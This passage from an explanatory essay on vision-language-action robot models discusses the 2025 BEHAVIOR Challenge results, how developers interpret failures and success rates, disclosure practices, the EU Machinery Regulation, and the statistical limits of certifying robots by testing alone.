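Competitions offer a better check, because someone else sets the test. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams had to control a simulated two-armed robot in 50 household tasks that averaged 6.6 minutes each. The organisers kept back ten versions of each task, with objects in new positions, for the final scoring. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak built the winning entry on π0.5 and describe it in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025).

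They gave the network a learned code for each task instead of a written instruction, because the test contained only tasks from the training data. Their experience therefore provides evidence about how a VLA's movements develop, but little about how it uses words.

Models trained on a single task never recovered from an error, but a model with the same design, trained on all 50 tasks, sometimes picked up objects it had dropped. The demonstrations contained almost no recoveries from mistakes, because when a human operator failed at a step, the simulation went back to the start of that step. Larchenko and colleagues suggest that the model learned to recover because training on more tasks exposed it to a wider range of situations.

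It is less clear how much this helped. The developers call recovery a key factor in improving the model in one place, but say elsewhere that the robot rarely learned to reopen its gripper after a failed grasp, and that the cases where it did learn this didn't raise overall success much. They also wrote a rule by hand that opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage of the task where it was never closed in the demonstrations. This rule roughly doubled success on selected tasks where failed grasps were common. Because they wrote the rule, the developers can explain why the gripper opens in those cases without examining the model's weights.

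The developers could explain some other failures without looking inside the network. In one task, the robot has to pick up a radio, switch it on and put it back. The camera picture is almost the same when the robot lifts the radio as when it returns it, so a policy that uses only the current picture can't distinguish the two stages. The team added a component that estimates the stage of the task and changes its estimate only when several recent predictions agree.

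The team watched failed attempts at 15 of the tasks and sorted them by apparent cause. Clumsy grasping or releasing accounted for about a third. Other categories included doing steps in the wrong order, "confusion" (odd behaviour that probably began when the robot reached a situation unlike its training data) and "unknown". These categories are useful for deciding what to fix, but they describe only how a failure looked to a person watching it.

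Larchenko and colleagues also used checkpoints, copies of the model saved periodically during the main training run, to find out what was limiting its performance. They fine-tuned each copy on one or two tasks. This improved performance a great deal early on, but later the main model did about as well without it, so they concluded that too little training had been the main limit. Few developers report tracking a model's development in this way. The team acknowledges that it was trying to win, ran few controlled comparisons and can't say how much each of its changes contributed.

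Another entrant's LessWrong post, *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, describes six weeks of training for the same challenge, a final score of 1.78%, and gains that mostly came "almost overnight". Its author thinks the robot's odd failures point to weaknesses in the design of VLAs in general, but one entry with so low a score can't establish that. The suddenness of the gains may not mean much either. Over 500 attempts, 1.78% is equivalent to about nine complete successes, so one or two tasks starting to work could account for most of the improvement.

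### What developers expected

Developers often say that their robots surprised them. Ai and colleagues use the words "to our surprise" about π0.7 folding laundry on the large two-armed robot. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence calls it "kind of mind blowing" that the whole approach works. Such remarks suggest that training can produce abilities its designers didn't plan, but they are hard to use as evidence unless someone wrote down beforehand what they expected.

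In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Holson says he chose a set of household challenges so that the easiest would take a month or two and the hardest a year or eighteen months. Robots did almost all of them within three months. He had misjudged how fast the whole field would progress, which is different from misjudging what a particular policy will do in a given kitchen.

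In Generalist AI's account, its developers could predict that a model would improve, but not which new abilities it would gain. The company had earlier found that its models improve predictably with scale, and GEN-1.5's average error in predicting movements in held-back recordings kept falling during training. But the developers didn't expect the model to learn a task from a single demonstration. They tried this only after noticing that fewer and fewer steps of fine-tuning were enough.

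### Reading a success rate

A published percentage can measure different things. The BEHAVIOR Challenge ranked teams by partial credit, the average share of a task's goals that the robot achieved, and also counted attempts in which the robot achieved every goal. The table gives both measures for the top five teams, on the published and hidden versions of the tasks.

| Team | Complete success, published | Complete success, hidden | Partial credit, published | Partial credit, hidden |
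|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larchenko and colleagues | 11.2% | 12.4% | 26.1% | 26.0% |
| Comet (Nvidia) | 14.4% | 11.4% | 18.3% | 25.1% |
| SimpleAI Robot | 14.0% | 10.8% | 19.4% | 15.9% |
| The North Star (Huawei) | 12.8% | 7.6% | 17.0% | 12.0% |
| Embodied Intelligence | 6.2% | 5.2% | 11.1% | 9.5% |

The winning robot scored 26% but finishes only one task in eight. It would have ranked fourth if only complete successes on the published tasks had counted. The North Star's fall from 12.8% to 7.6% would be unlikely to happen by chance over 500 attempts per set, and may mean that the team's choices suited the published versions too closely.

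Ai and colleagues report that a robot running π0.7 completed shirt folding as often as experienced human operators, but its average progress through the task was 85.6%, compared with 90.9% for the operators.

Developers vary a good deal in what they disclose. The π0.7 paper reports lower success on new tasks than on familiar ones, and says that the developers kept recordings from their generalisation tests out of the training data. Including those recordings could have trained the robot on the tasks used to test it. But the paper lists the kinds of recording in the training data without the hours of each. It also gives the robot's speed only relative to the company's earlier models, so a reader can't tell how many boxes it builds in an hour. Generalist AI's announcement gives neither the size of its model nor the hours of its data. Larchenko and colleagues released their code and weights,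 along with the score of every published test attempt.

Some developers also issue model cards, short documents that describe a model and how its developers tested it. Physical Intelligence has one for π0.6, the model before π0.7. A card's results apply to the checkpoint the company tested. If a customer fine-tunes that checkpoint on fifty recordings of her own kitchen, the result is a new policy that needs its own tests.

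Independent benchmarks could fill part of the gap. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes RoboLab, whose organisers run every test themselves, so nobody can submit flattering results of their own. This also means it covers few models. Its tasks are simulated and mostly involve picking things up and putting them down, so it couldn't confirm the air-fryer or dustpan results.

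### What European law will ask

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It contains rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. Before selling such a machine, the manufacturer must assess the foreseeable hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves as intended. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to show this data to the authorities on request.

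These rules fit a robot that learns while its owner uses it. They fit a VLA less well if its weights stay fixed until the company sends an update, although its behaviour may change just as much. An outside body must assess learned components that perform a safety function. If a conventional controller limits the arm's force and stops it when a person comes close, the manufacturer may be able to argue that the VLA choosing which cup to lift performs no safety function.

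The regulation requires such machines, where relevant, to tell their operators in a comprehensible way what they are going to do and why. It doesn't require an account of the network's internal computation. A comprehensible explanation can still be wrong about the cause of the robot's behaviour, and an inspector couldn't detect the error from the explanation alone.

### Testing without knowing the mechanism

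An engineer might argue that if a robot passes enough tests, its developers don't need to explain its activations. A manufacturer can certify a climbing rope by loading samples until they break, without describing the molecules in the fibres.

The BEHAVIOR results partly support this. The winning team's partial credit was almost the same on the published and hidden tasks, although nobody could say what each part of its system contributed. But the hidden tasks changed only the positions of objects, within the same range. In LIBERO, models that did well on the standard test mostly failed once researchers moved the objects further. A rope's strength varies with a few things that a tester can control, such as load, wear and temperature, whereas a household robot meets new combinations of rooms, objects and sentences every day.

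Tests can also miss rare failures, even when they resemble normal use. If a robot fails each attempt independently with probability p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3 ÷ n, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably possible after n straight successes. After 300 straight successes, the failure rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a robot that carries out 20 requests a day would fail about once every five days.

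To show that a mishap happens at most once in 100,000 attempts, a tester needs about 300,000 attempts without one. At five minutes each, these would take one robot nearly three years of nonstop testing. An update to the model's weights could make the results obsolete, and companies update their models far more often than every three years.

Engineers can avoid much of this by certifying the parts they designed. Limits on force, speed and reach hold whatever the vision-language-action model outputs, and a tester can check them with ordinary tests. For an arm that packs identical boxes behind a barrier, such limits and a few hundred trials may well be enough. The limits are less useful for a robot that takes any instruction in any kitchen, because it can do something dangerous, such as putting a plastic bowl into a hot oven, without exceeding them.

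For that kind of robot, even partial knowledge of the mechanism can make testing more efficient by helping developers choose what to test. For example, if a feature could represent either a cup or the place where the cup is usually kept, developers can next test the robot with the cup somewhere else.
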